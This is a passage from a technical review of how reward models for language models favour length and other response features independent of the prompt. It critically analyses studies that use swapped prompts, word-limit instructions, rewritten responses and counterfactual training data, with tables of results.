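Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, treat this as a problem of cause and effect. They assume that two quantities determine which response a labeller chooses. The signal, S, depends on the prompt and both responses, and measures how much better one response meets the request. The artefact, A, depends on the responses alone. Their examples of artefacts are length, formatting such as bold type and bullet points, and stock openings like "Sure, here is the response". In symbols, the assumption is

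P(y₁ beats y₂ | x, y₁, y₂) = P(y₁ beats y₂ | S, A)

They think a reward model should use S and ignore A, but they prove that ordinary training cannot always tell whether the labels depend on A. Their proof uses an extreme case in which S and A are perfectly correlated. If A always equals 2S, a score of 3S makes exactly the same predictions as a score of S + A, so no number of preference pairs could reveal which score the labellers used. The correlation is weaker in real data, but the two scores will still be hard to tell apart if the longer response usually answers the prompt better.

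Neither response fits an unrelated prompt, so S drops to about zero while A stays the same. A model that learned 3S then has no preference, while a model that learned S + A still prefers the response with more of the artefact. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest swapping prompts to estimate how much artefacts bias a preference dataset. Cai and colleagues applied much the same idea to finished reward models with their random-prompt set.

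The word "artefact" assumes too much, because by this definition A includes everything about the responses that doesn't depend on the prompt, and some of that is quality. If one response says that Canberra is the capital of Australia and the other says Sydney, the first is better under nearly any prompt. The training recipe of Liu and colleagues labels a pair a tie when neither response belongs to the prompt, even if only one of them is true. That may do little harm, since nobody needs a good ranking of off-topic responses. But a preference that survives a swap isn't necessarily a bias, let alone a length bias.

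### Other reasons for a stable choice

Some responses are better whatever the prompt, because they are better written, more accurate or less harmful. For example, a reply that explains how to break into a neighbour's house is worse than a polite refusal even when the prompt asks for cat names. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data contain many such pairs, and even a perfect reward model would rank the same response higher in most of them after the prompt was swapped. A researcher who uses such data should report consistency separately for the harmlessness pairs.

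Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide some indirect evidence on how much of the reward reflects quality. They compared the rewards from six models with the five human ratings in HelpSteer2 (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). The ratings accounted for 31% to 42% of the variation in reward between responses to the same prompt, so a good part of the difference in reward matches something people noticed too. The share due to quality that holds under any prompt must be smaller, because the raters had read the prompt and verbosity is close to length.

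The preference may also survive because the longer response contains more information. Hu and colleagues found that length affected GPT-4's judgements mainly through the amount of information, and a reward model that favours informative text would keep choosing the longer response under a swapped prompt. This is still a flaw, since facts about routers don't help someone name a cat, but it differs from counting tokens because such a model wouldn't reward empty padding.

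Formatting and tone can also decide a choice under any prompt. The reward model that lost over 20 points of accuracy when Wu and colleagues replaced boxed answers with headings had such a preference, as did the models that scored positive words higher. In the newer models, simple text features probably don't explain most of the reward. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski predicted rewards from the response's topic, some text features and numerical summaries of its meaning, but explained only 7% to 35% of the variance on unseen prompts. Much of that variance is between prompts and doesn't affect comparisons of two responses to the same prompt, so the share explained within a pair could be higher or lower.

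### When the response gives the question away

A response often reveals what the question was. For example, a reward model could judge whether "To reset your router, hold the button for ten seconds" is good advice without seeing the prompt.

The best example is Xu and colleagues' study of mathematics reward models. Besides the drop in correct answers under wrong questions, they measured how much each change to the input disturbed the ranking of the solutions. They sampled 4, 8, 16 or 32 solutions per problem, scored them with the smaller Skywork model before and after the change, and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same. Removing the question always gave the highest correlation. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions gave a lower one, as did deleting the first half of each solution.

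The correlation also rose with the number of solutions, which Xu and colleagues take to mean that rankings are more stable in larger sets. The increase may instead be an artefact of small samples. If the two sets of scores followed a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9, the expected rank correlation would be 0.78 with 4 solutions and 0.88 with 32.

Choosing the best of 16 solutions gave 66.5% accuracy with the question, 66.1% without it, and 65.5% with the first half of each solution missing. Without selection, the language model's accuracy was 64.4%. Removing the question therefore reduced the gain from selection by about a fifth, and removing half of each solution reduced it by about half.

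These models were trained on labels that mark a solution as correct or incorrect, not on preference pairs, and a chat response rarely repeats its question as fully as a worked solution does. Still, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found something similar for chat. They measured the share of variation in reward that lies between prompts, which is high when responses to the same prompt get similar scores. On HelpSteer2, this share was 34% to 64% across their six models. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, it was still 44% to 59%, although the input no longer included the prompts that showed which responses belonged together. For three models, the internal state at the last token under the fixed instruction predicted 38% to 65% of the variance in the average reward that each real prompt's responses had received.

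Length doesn't seem to explain why preferences survive a change of prompt, since adjusting the rewards for length, with the real prompts in place, lowered the shares by at most five points. The models may not be inferring the question from the answers either. Two answers about routers share a subject and vocabulary, which alone could give them similar scores.

This explanation fits the empty-prompt results on OpenAssistant better than the random-prompt ones, since wrong questions disrupted even the mathematics models.

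### How much the prompt matters to the model

A simpler possibility is that the reward model barely uses the prompt. Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Lost in the Context*, using a reward model they trained on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. They call the prompt the "context" because many prompts in this data are whole conversations.

Dou and colleagues first looked at attention from the last token, where the model computes the reward. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a language model processes a later one. Depending on the layer, 5% to 22% of the attention went to the context, 6% to 20% to the response, and the remaining 60% to 89% to the special tokens that mark where texts begin and end. They conclude that the model neglects the context and relies mostly on the response, but in most layers the response got less attention than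 the context did.

Attention is a poor measure of influence. By the time the model reaches the last token, the response tokens have taken up information from the context through their own attention. The last token can therefore get information about the context by attending to the response.

Dou and colleagues also report that the model attends more to the context when it judges a pair correctly. But the weights they compare add up to about 1 over the context for both correct and incorrect judgements, so they show how attention was spread within the context, not how much the context received.

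Their other experiment is more informative. They deleted the context step by step from the beginning and measured accuracy on the validation pairs:

| Share of the context deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| 50% | 71.88% |
| 90% | 68.48% |
| 97% | 61.84% |

Dou and colleagues emphasise that deleting 90% of the context led to a drop of only 3.5 points. However, the remaining 10% was the end of the context, which contains the user's latest question. In a context of 200 tokens, 20 would be left, which is enough for a short question. They also found that the passages relevant to judging a response tend to come near the end. Deleting the next 7% led to a further drop of 6.6 points, almost twice the drop from deleting the first 90%.

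The length rule scored 58% on the pairs that Zhao and colleagues took from the same collection. If it does about as well here, the model beat it by 14 points with the full context and lost about 10 of those points when 97% of the context was deleted. So this model depended on the prompt, or at least on the last part of it. The OpenAssistant models lost almost nothing without their prompts, perhaps because they were trained on about 2,300 pairs and this one on 161,000.

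A training experiment suggests that reward models could still make better use of the context. Dou and colleagues had a language model mark the relevant parts of each context, and trained a reward model to attend more to those parts. They then trained one policy against this reward model and another against an ordinary one. The policy trained against the new reward model won 38% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 22%, with the rest tied. On summaries it won 62% and lost 29%. The extra training term may have helped in other ways, but these results are stronger evidence than the attention weights.

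### One response under two prompts

Dou and colleagues also edited a few contexts by hand so that a good response no longer suited them. In their main example, the reward stayed high, going from 2.87 to 2.95. These two numbers are not comparable for a reward model trained on preference pairs, so they don't prove that the model ignored the edit.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski give the proof. Take any reward r and add an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

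r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

The added amount cancels out of every margin, so the Bradley-Terry loss, the accuracy and the best-of-n choice are identical for r and r′, whatever c is. For one response under two prompts, it does not cancel:

r′(x, y) − r′(x′, y) = r(x, y) − r(x′, y) + c(x) − c(x′)

Because c can take any value, this difference can too. If we added 3 to every reward under the original context and nothing under the edited one, the reward in the example would fall from 5.87 to 2.95 when the context is edited. This reward model would fit the preference pairs exactly as well as the old one.

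The proof doesn't extend to models trained to predict ratings. Their squared error includes a term that grows when the average reward for a prompt differs from the average rating, so training pulls c(x) towards a definite value. The same is broadly true of the models of Xu and colleagues, which learn to output the probability that a solution is correct, so changes in their scores under a wrong question are meaningful.

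Averages over many random swaps are also safer than single cases. Each prompt makes up about the same share of the right prompts as of the wrong ones, so c(x) roughly cancels. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored each HelpSteer2 response under its own prompt, four random prompts, and three related prompts that asked for something else. The table shows how far the score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores, and how often the response's own prompt gave a higher score than all four random ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance.

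| Reward model | Learned from | Drop, random prompts | Drop, related prompts | Own prompt highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Pairs | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
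| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.37 | 1.77 | 94% |

A control experiment tested whether the original prompts raised every score by replacing each response with the same polite sentence, which thanks the user for the question and promises to help. Against random prompts, the original prompt then came first in 19% to 21% of cases, as expected by chance. Against the three related prompts, where chance is 25%, two models still favoured the original, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 in 47% of cases and DPA-Mistral-7B in 43%. Part of these two models' drop under related prompts therefore comes from the prompts themselves rather than from how well the response fits them.

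A small formatting error, such as leaving out the token that marks the end of the text, can hide most of the effect of a random prompt. In four of the models, removing that token shrank the drop under random prompts by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations. A researcher who made this mistake could easily conclude that the models ignore their prompts.

These six models give clearly lower scores when the prompt is wrong, so ignoring the prompt is not a good general explanation for why their preferences survive. But if both responses' scores drop by the same amount, the margin between them doesn't change. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the scores into components, the general bonus for having the right prompt was 4 to 18 times as large as the effect of which response the model was scoring.

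### Prompts that should reverse the choice

Comparing margins avoids the problem with c(x). Take a long and a short response, and write two prompts, one that calls for the long response and one that calls for the short one. Let m₁ be the margin of the long response under the first prompt and m₂ its margin under the second. Then

fixed preference = (m₁ + m₂) / 2

effect of the prompt = (m₁ − m₂) / 2

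Suppose a reward model scores the long router answer 1.5 higher than the short one when the user asks for full details, and 0.5 higher when the user asks for one sentence. The fixed preference for the long answer is the average of these margins, 1.0, and the prompt shifts the margin by 0.5 in either direction. The long answer wins both times because the fixed preference is larger than the prompt's effect. For the choice to reverse correctly, the prompt's effect has to be larger than the fixed preference, whichever answer that preference favors.

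This also distinguishes fair stable preferences from unfair ones. An unrelated prompt can't do that, because it gives no reason to prefer either response. It is fair for a model to always prefer Canberra to Sydney, since no sensible question about Australia's capital calls for the wrong city, but unfair for it to prefer the long router answer even when the user wants one sentence.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built on this idea. Zhou and Li started from 1,097 tasks in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had language models write four responses to each in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then compared the four responses and wrote a new prompt for each, describing a situation in which that response would be the right one. In one task, about the meaning of "armed robbery", the new prompt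 for a short, formal response is a request for a precise legal definition, while the one for a long, chatty response is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop.

Each response is therefore the right choice for one prompt and a wrong choice for the other three. A reward model that ignores the prompt picks the same winner each time. Unless it gives ties, it scores exactly 50% on pairs and 25% when choosing among all four, even if it favors longer or better-written responses.

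The last column of the table below is derived from the pairwise accuracy. Each pair of responses appears under both of their prompts, so if the same response wins both times, the model is right once and wrong once. With accuracy a, at most 2(1 − a) of the pairs can have the same winner both times, and the share reaches that limit if the model never gets a pair wrong under both prompts.

| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Same winner under both prompts |
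|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that ignores the prompt | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | At most 60% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 67.99% | 46.62% | At most 64% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 67.33% | 45.28% | At most 65% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 62.68% | 39.26% | At most 75% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 55.38% | 31.07% | At most 89% |

The first Skywork model had the highest pairwise accuracy of the 24 configurations that Zhou and Li tested. It reversed its choice correctly in at least 40% of pairs, so its choices do depend on what the user wants. But it may have kept the same winner in up to 60% of pairs, even though the prompts were written to call for different responses. The last model in the table is a chat model trained directly on preferences, with its own probabilities used as the reward. It scored not far above a model that ignores the prompt.

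One configuration, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct grading each response separately, scored below 50%, with 43.77% of pairs correct. Ties probably explain this, because a judge that grades responses separately often gives both the same grade, and the benchmark counts a tie as wrong.

A perfect score may not be possible, because language models wrote the prompts and did most of the checking, while people inspected a random 20% of the data. Some prompts also only imply the style, so a reward model has to infer, for example, that a workshop for teenagers calls for casual language. A wrong choice could therefore mean that the model used the prompt but inferred the wrong style.

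*RMGAP* also includes two paraphrases of every prompt and reports how often a model ranks the four responses identically under all three versions. A researcher can therefore use the same data to test whether a model's choices stay the same when only the wording changes and whether they change when the request does. To study length bias, a researcher could select the pairs that differ mainly in conciseness and compute the fixed preference for the longer response.

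Cai and colleagues tested length more directly. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chosen response of each OpenAssistant pair twice, keeping the meaning, which usually produced two versions of different lengths. They then added a word limit between those lengths to the prompt, so that both versions answered the question but only one met the limit. For example, if the versions had 60 and 100 words, the prompt asked for 80 words or less. All six reward models picked the version within the limit close to 50% of the time.

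Cai and colleagues conclude that the models are biased by length but cannot apply their sense of length to an instruction. How well the result supports this depends on the mix of instructions. They explain the construction for limits of the form "or less", and elsewhere in the paper they also use "or more". Write p for how often a model picks the longer version under "or more" and q for how often it does so under "or less". With equal numbers of both,

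accuracy = (p + 1 − q) / 2

This is 50% whenever p equals q. A model that always picks the longer version and one that picks at random both get 50%, so a score of 50% would show that the instruction has no overall effect on the choices, but not how strong the length bias is.

If every limit were of the form "or less", a model that always picked the longer version would score 0%, and the same score of 50% would instead mean that the models chose the shorter version half the time. That would be evidence against a strong length bias between versions with the same meaning, unless the instruction was counteracting the bias. Reporting p and q separately would settle this.

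The margins would be informative too. If a model's margin for the longer version falls from 1.5 to 0.5 when the limit changes from "or more" to "or less", the model still prefers the longer version in both cases. It therefore scores 50% on a balanced set, the same as a model whose margin doesn't move. But the first model does respond to the instruction, and its choices would be correct if its fixed preference for length were small enough.

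## Rewriting responses so that only the length changes

Cai and colleagues took the responses for their word-limit test from a larger experiment, in which they kept the prompts and the content of the responses but changed the lengths. A reward model that judges content should pick the same content at any length, while one with a length bias should sometimes switch to whichever version is longer. This test fits the definition of length bias better than a blank prompt or shuffled tokens do, and it uses ordinary text. However, another language model usually writes the new versions, and it rarely changes only the length.

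### A length-balanced test set

Cai and colleagues started from the OpenAssistant test set, where the length rule scores 59.78%. They turned each pair into two new ones, one with a longer rejected response and one with a longer chosen response:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the chosen response twice.
2. GPT-4o expands the rejected response to make it longer than one of these rewrites, and separately compresses it to make it shorter than the other.
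3. A second prompt asks GPT-4o whether each new version still means the same as the original.
4. A program compares the lengths, because GPT-4o is poor at writing to a given length.

The length rule ranks only one of the two new pairs correctly, so it scores 50%. The six ordinary reward models scored between 54.26% and 60.75%, and only one exceeded 60%.

Four of the six accuracies are consistent with a total of 376 pairs, and the other two with 372. If each of the 368 original pairs had produced two new ones, there would be 736. So about half of the originals seem to be missing, probably because GPT-4o could not produce versions that passed both checks.

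Twenty volunteers then judged ten random items each. Cai and colleagues told them to consider only the quality of the content and to ignore length and format. The volunteers agreed with the labels in 181 of 200 cases (90.5%), which is surprisingly high for pairs that began as a top response and its runner-up. The checks may have removed many of the close calls, or expanding and compressing may have made the rejected responses visibly worse. The result is good evidence that the labels still fit the content, but it doesn't show that people have no preference about length, since the volunteers had been told to ignore it.

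### What the balanced accuracies can show

The reward models' performance dropped only slightly on the balanced set, though Cai and colleagues describe it as notably lower. Five models lost between 2.0 and 4.7 points compared with the original set and one gained 2.8, while the length rule lost almost 10. All six models beat the length rule on the balanced set, up from three on the original set.

If the models choose by content, their accuracy should drop only slightly, because they would pick the same content in both new pairs. A judge that follows length should still do well when the chosen response is longer and badly when it is shorter, and the balanced set weights the two cases equally. For Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, the counts inferred from the breakdown by length gap give accuracies of 88.9% and 24.5% for these cases, which average 56.7%. The same calculation works for the other two models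 in that breakdown.

| Reward model | Expected if content explains the choices | Expected if length explains the gap | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 62.8% | 56.7% | 60.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.0% | 54.8% | 59.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.9% | 52.2% | 55.59% |

All three results fall between the two predictions, slightly closer to the content prediction. But each has a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, and the pairs that dropped out may have differed from the rest, so the results don't rule out either explanation for any of the models.

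Reporting the accuracy separately for longer and shorter chosen responses would be much more informative. The content explanation predicts no difference between the two, and the length explanation predicts a difference of 64 points for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. The combined accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, because a model with a length bias can get the same score as a model without one. For example, a model with no length bias could score 60% by picking the right content at both lengths for 60% of the originals and the wrong content at both lengths for the rest. A model that picks the right content at both lengths for only 20% of the originals would also score 60% if it picked the longer response for the rest.

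Cai and colleagues also ran a simpler test that needs no labels. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each chosen response at three lengths while keeping its meaning, then scored all three versions under the original prompt. In their plots for ordinary reward models built on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores rose with length. This is the best evidence in their paper that these models favour length, or at least something GPT-4o adds when it lengthens a response. How many choices this affects depends on how large the rise is compared with the score margins between real responses.

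Given the rising scores, these two models should have scored below 50% on the word-limit test, not close to it, if all the limits had been of the form "or less". The set therefore probably contained "or more" limits too, so the scores near 50% aren't evidence against a length bias.

### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared length with structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of the five features, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite the responses to amplify that feature and leave the rest unchanged. The questions for length came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the majority decided.

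The study tested four reward models, all trained on the same Skywork collection of preference pairs, and three language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). It reports skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the amplified version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model disagrees with the human majority.

The models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the more structured version in 89.5%. Averaged over all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with it in more than 50% of pairs for jargon and vagueness and in about 15% for structure. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the reward models' disagreement on length as substantial. The language models acting as judges differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness.

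The skew can be misleading without the human figures. If a model prefers the amplified version in a share m of pairs and people do so in a share h, then

miscalibration ≥ |m − h|

If the 89.5% skew toward structure holds for the reward models, whose miscalibration was about 15%, people must have preferred the structured version in at least 74% of pairs. Most of the skew would then match people's own preference, so the 89.5% figure alone would overstate the models' bias.

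The 60.1% for length is also hard to interpret by itself. With 100 pairs, the standard error can be as high as 5 points, and averaging over several models reduces it only partly because they all judged the same pairs. The result is not far from the 50% we would expect if the models had no preference. The models could still have a length bias if people preferred the longer version much less than half the time.

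The miscalibration is hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that people disagree with each other about responses with nearly the same content. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of choosing the version that most people would prefer. A majority of three then picks that version 64.8% of the time, and two separate panels of three would disagree on 45.6% of pairs. If the chance is 80%, they would disagree on 18.6%. A miscalibration of about 40% could therefore come from a poor reward model or from pairs on which people are divided. A second human panel judging the same pairs would provide a baseline for human disagreement.

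Correlations are stronger evidence that the models and people differ. On average across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's, so people slightly disliked the amplified versions. These averages don't show how much of the difference is due to length.

### Concise and wordy mathematics solutions

Fein and colleagues provide the main evidence on current reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. They used GSM8K because a math solution can be made much longer and still be correct.

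They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and sampled one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with the same answer, which brought the average to 477 words. They left the incorrect solutions unchanged. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher.

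| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Wordy correct solution | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The DeBERTa model doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths are similar, so its 83.7% almost entirely reflects how often it scores the longer text higher. If a developer had tested the five models only with wordy correct solutions, this one would have looked the best at evaluating mathematics.

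The four newer models show the opposite pattern. They are fairly good at picking the correct solution when it is concise but much worse when it is wordy, and the AllenAI model then drops almost to chance. Selecting training data against verbosity seems to have gone too far.

The correlation between reward and length would have given a different impression. Fein and colleagues measured it across all responses in RewardBench 2, among 64 responses to the same prompt from AlpacaEval (a set of general instructions), and among 64 solutions to the same GSM8K problem.

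| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

All four newer models show a clearly positive correlation between length and reward on RewardBench 2, although they penalise a correct solution for being wordy. Part of the reason is that the correlation pools responses to different prompts. Among solutions to the same problem, it is close to zero, but that doesn't reveal the penalty either. Longer solutions also differ from shorter ones in other ways, and few may be as wordy as the rewritten ones. So the correlation doesn't reliably predict even whether lengthening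 a particular response will raise or lower its reward.

Current reward models still have a length bias on school mathematics, but it is mostly against long answers. The evidence on open-ended questions is weaker. The correlations within a prompt are small, and positive for the three Skywork models. The reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues were trained on an older version of the Skywork data, so their results may not apply to the newer models.

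The mathematics test would be stronger if Fein and colleagues had lengthened the incorrect solutions too. A language model with 8 billion parameters can make a mistake while adding 300 words, even when the prompt tells it to keep the answer, and a reward model would be right to penalise that mistake. Comparing wordy correct solutions with wordy incorrect ones would help separate the effect of length from the effect of such mistakes. If accuracy returned to its original level, the drop would come from something both wordy versions share, such as length. If accuracy stayed low, the rewriting would probably have damaged the correct solutions or made their correctness harder to recognise.

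### When the extra words carry information

A language model asked to lengthen a response usually adds facts, examples or explanations, which increases what Hu and colleagues call information mass as well as length. Their experiments used instructions that change the style of a response. One instruction is to give thorough detail on all relevant aspects, which mainly increases information mass. Others are to include offensive language, contradictions, prejudice or faulty logic, which mainly lowers desirability and need not make the response longer.

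Bharadwaj and colleagues' length example shows how hard it is to change a response's length without changing how much information it contains. A 10-word sentence says that exercise is good for the heart, the muscles and stress. The 41-word version adds that the exercise could be jogging or cycling, that it should last 30 minutes a day, and that it lowers cortisol. The longer version is stuffier and contains more jargon, but someone who wants to start exercising could reasonably prefer it.

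People typically rate a thorough explanation with supporting evidence above a brief and vague one, as Zhao and colleagues note. A reward model should therefore prefer the longer version in more than 50% of pairs if that version says more. If the extra words add nothing, it should probably prefer the longer version in fewer than 50%, because padding wastes the reader's time.

The way to separate the two effects is to write two longer versions of equal length, one with padding and one with useful information. The rewards then give

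effect of padding = r(padded) − r(original)

effect of information = r(informative) − r(padded)

Suppose a reward model scores the 40-token router answer 1.0, the 90-token answer that wishes the user luck 1.4, and the 90-token answer that warns about the Wi-Fi password 1.9. Comparing only the first and third answers would suggest a length bias of 0.9. The padding accounts for 0.4 of that difference, and the other 0.5 comes from preferring the warning, as most people would.

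None of the three studies fully separates length from content. GPT-4o compares the meaning of each rewrite in the balanced set with the original, but it might miss a small added fact. Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation and context, so their wordy solutions contain more than padding. This matters less for their test, because a reward model should not prefer a wrong solution to a correct one whether or not the extra words are useful. But it means the newer models may be penalising explanation as well as padding.

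### The rewriting model's own style

The language model that rewrites a response also leaves traces of its own style, such as favourite words, smoother grammar or a different layout. If a researcher compares a human-written response with a longer version by GPT-4o, the reward model may prefer the longer one because it likes GPT-4o's style:

r(longer version) − r(original) = effect of length + effect of rewriting

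Bharadwaj and colleagues account for the style changes that rewriting introduces by using a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites each response twice. A language model first makes the response longer, then rewrites the longer version to about the original length. The researchers compare the scores of these two rewrites. Suppose the original scores 1.0, the longer version 1.8 and the version rewritten back 1.5. Comparing the longer version with the original would give a length effect of 0.8, while RATE gives 0.3. This works if both rewrites change the style equally. It would fail if, say, the second rewrite also lost a fact that was in the original.

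Reward models respond to the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 chat responses, measured how much more probable each was under one language model than under the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the correlation was positive in all five reward models, from 0.18 to 0.37, so responses in its style tended to get higher scores. The measure requires the probability of every token, which they couldn't get for OpenAI's models, so nobody can use this method to check how much GPT-4o's style affected the balanced set.

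Style is unlikely to explain the mathematics results, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote all the solutions. The four reward models that penalised its wordy rewrites also weakly preferred its style (correlations of 0.10 to 0.19). But the wordy solutions were second drafts and the concise ones were first drafts, a difference that RATE would have corrected for.

In the balanced set, GPT-4o rewrote both the chosen and the rejected responses, so most of its style should cancel out. However, it expanded or compressed the rejected responses and only reworded the chosen ones. A reward model could identify the rejected response from signs of expansion or compression, which would raise its accuracy for reasons unrelated to its judgement of content. Expanding or compressing the chosen response instead in half of the pairs would avoid this problem.

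### Rewriting compared with damaging the input

Blanking or swapping the prompt and shuffling the tokens require only the test set and the reward model. These controls add no text written by another model, so they can't introduce new facts or a new style, and a researcher can repeat them with very few resources. Building the balanced set took at least eight GPT-4o calls per original pair, four to write the new versions and four to check them, plus human judges to confirm the labels.

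However, rewriting avoids the unnatural inputs of the simpler controls. It tests how a reward model scores a longer answer to a real question, which is much closer to what matters in training, because a policy can easily learn to write longer answers but can't change the user's prompt.

A researcher who has already made the rewritten versions can also score them under swapped prompts. Suppose the longer version scores 0.4 higher than the shorter one under the original prompt. If the gap is still 0.4 under an unrelated prompt, such as a request for cat names, the preference has nothing to do with answering the question. If the gap drops to 0.05, the reward model was probably rewarding a fuller answer, and the next step would be to check whether the longer version really contains more information.

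## Training on the same counterfactuals

A researcher who builds a pair of responses that exposes a length bias usually knows which one should have won, so the pair can also be used as training data. Since 2024, several groups have trained reward models on swapped prompts, word limits and rewritten responses, the same edits that other researchers use as tests. These models generally show less length bias, but a model trained on one kind of edit tends to pass tests of that kind even if nothing else about it has changed.

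### Responses from other prompts

Liu and colleagues, who divide what drives a preference into signal and artefact, made their extra training data by shuffling. They matched each preference pair with two others drawn at random, which gives one prompt and six responses, two written for that prompt and four written for other prompts. Six responses form 15 pairs, of which one is the original. The other 14 get labels by rule:

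- In eight pairs, a response written for the prompt meets one that wasn't, and the on-topic response wins, even if a labeller had originally rejected it.
- In six pairs, neither response was written for the prompt, and the label is a tie.

Two of the six ties contain the chosen and the rejected response from the same other pair, so they are exactly what a random-prompt set contains. For a reward model that gives single scores, a tie with margin m would add the loss

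tie loss = −½ log sigmoid(m) − ½ log sigmoid(−m)

which is smallest at m = 0. Liu and colleagues used a model that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that one is better, so the target for a tie was 50%.

They started with 700,000 preference pairs and trained an ordinary model on Gemma-2-9b-it. That model then judged a random half of the new pairs, and they kept only those where its probability was at least 0.2 away from the label. The final training set had 2.4 million examples, so roughly a third of the 4.9 million new pairs must have passed this filter. About 700,000 of the 4.9 million were random-prompt pairs. The main results don't show how many of those the ordinary model got wrong, which would have been by far the largest random-prompt test of any reward model.

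The retrained model, RRM, had an average accuracy of 84.15% on RewardBench, up from 80.61%. Accuracy rose from 51.54% to 65.57% in Chat Hard and from 78.54% to 83.90% in Safety, but fell slightly in Chat, from 97.77% to 96.51%. The labels in Chat favour longer responses and those in Chat Hard favour shorter ones, so a weaker length bias would produce roughly these changes in the two categories.

The reasoning results don't fit that explanation. The correct answers are mostly shorter, especially in mathematics, yet accuracy fell from 94.58% to 90.62%. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts matter less in mathematics and coding. The ties may also have lowered accuracy, because they treat a correct solution and a wrong one as equally good under an unrelated prompt. This discourages the model from judging a solution without relying on the prompt, which mathematics reward models can do quite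 well.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, because RewardBench 2 has succeeded the benchmark and later recipes control length more directly. The effect on policies is still informative. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each policy's answers with GPT-4's. The length-controlled win rate corrects for differences in length. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a policy on preference pairs, which here came from the reward model's rankings. ODIN is an earlier method that gives a reward model separate outputs for quality and length.

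| Reward model and method | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Mean length, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM, best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary, DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN, DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM without ties, DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |
| RRM, DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |

RRM helped, but the ties contributed almost nothing. Leaving them out changed the length-controlled win rate by less than a point and the mean length by one character. On MT-Bench, the version without ties scored slightly higher overall (8.44 against 8.31). So most of the benefit came from pairs of one on-topic and one off-topic response.

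### Passing the random-prompt test with the bias intact

A model can satisfy all 14 new labels and still choose by length. Suppose a reward model gives 0.01 points per word to a response that is on the prompt's topic and nothing to one that isn't. An on-topic response always beats an off-topic one, and two off-topic responses always tie. On a random-prompt set, the model has no preference, so if ties are broken at random, its accuracy and consistency are both about 50%, which looks like a perfect result. But given a 90-word and a 40-word answer to a real question about routers, it always picks the longer one.

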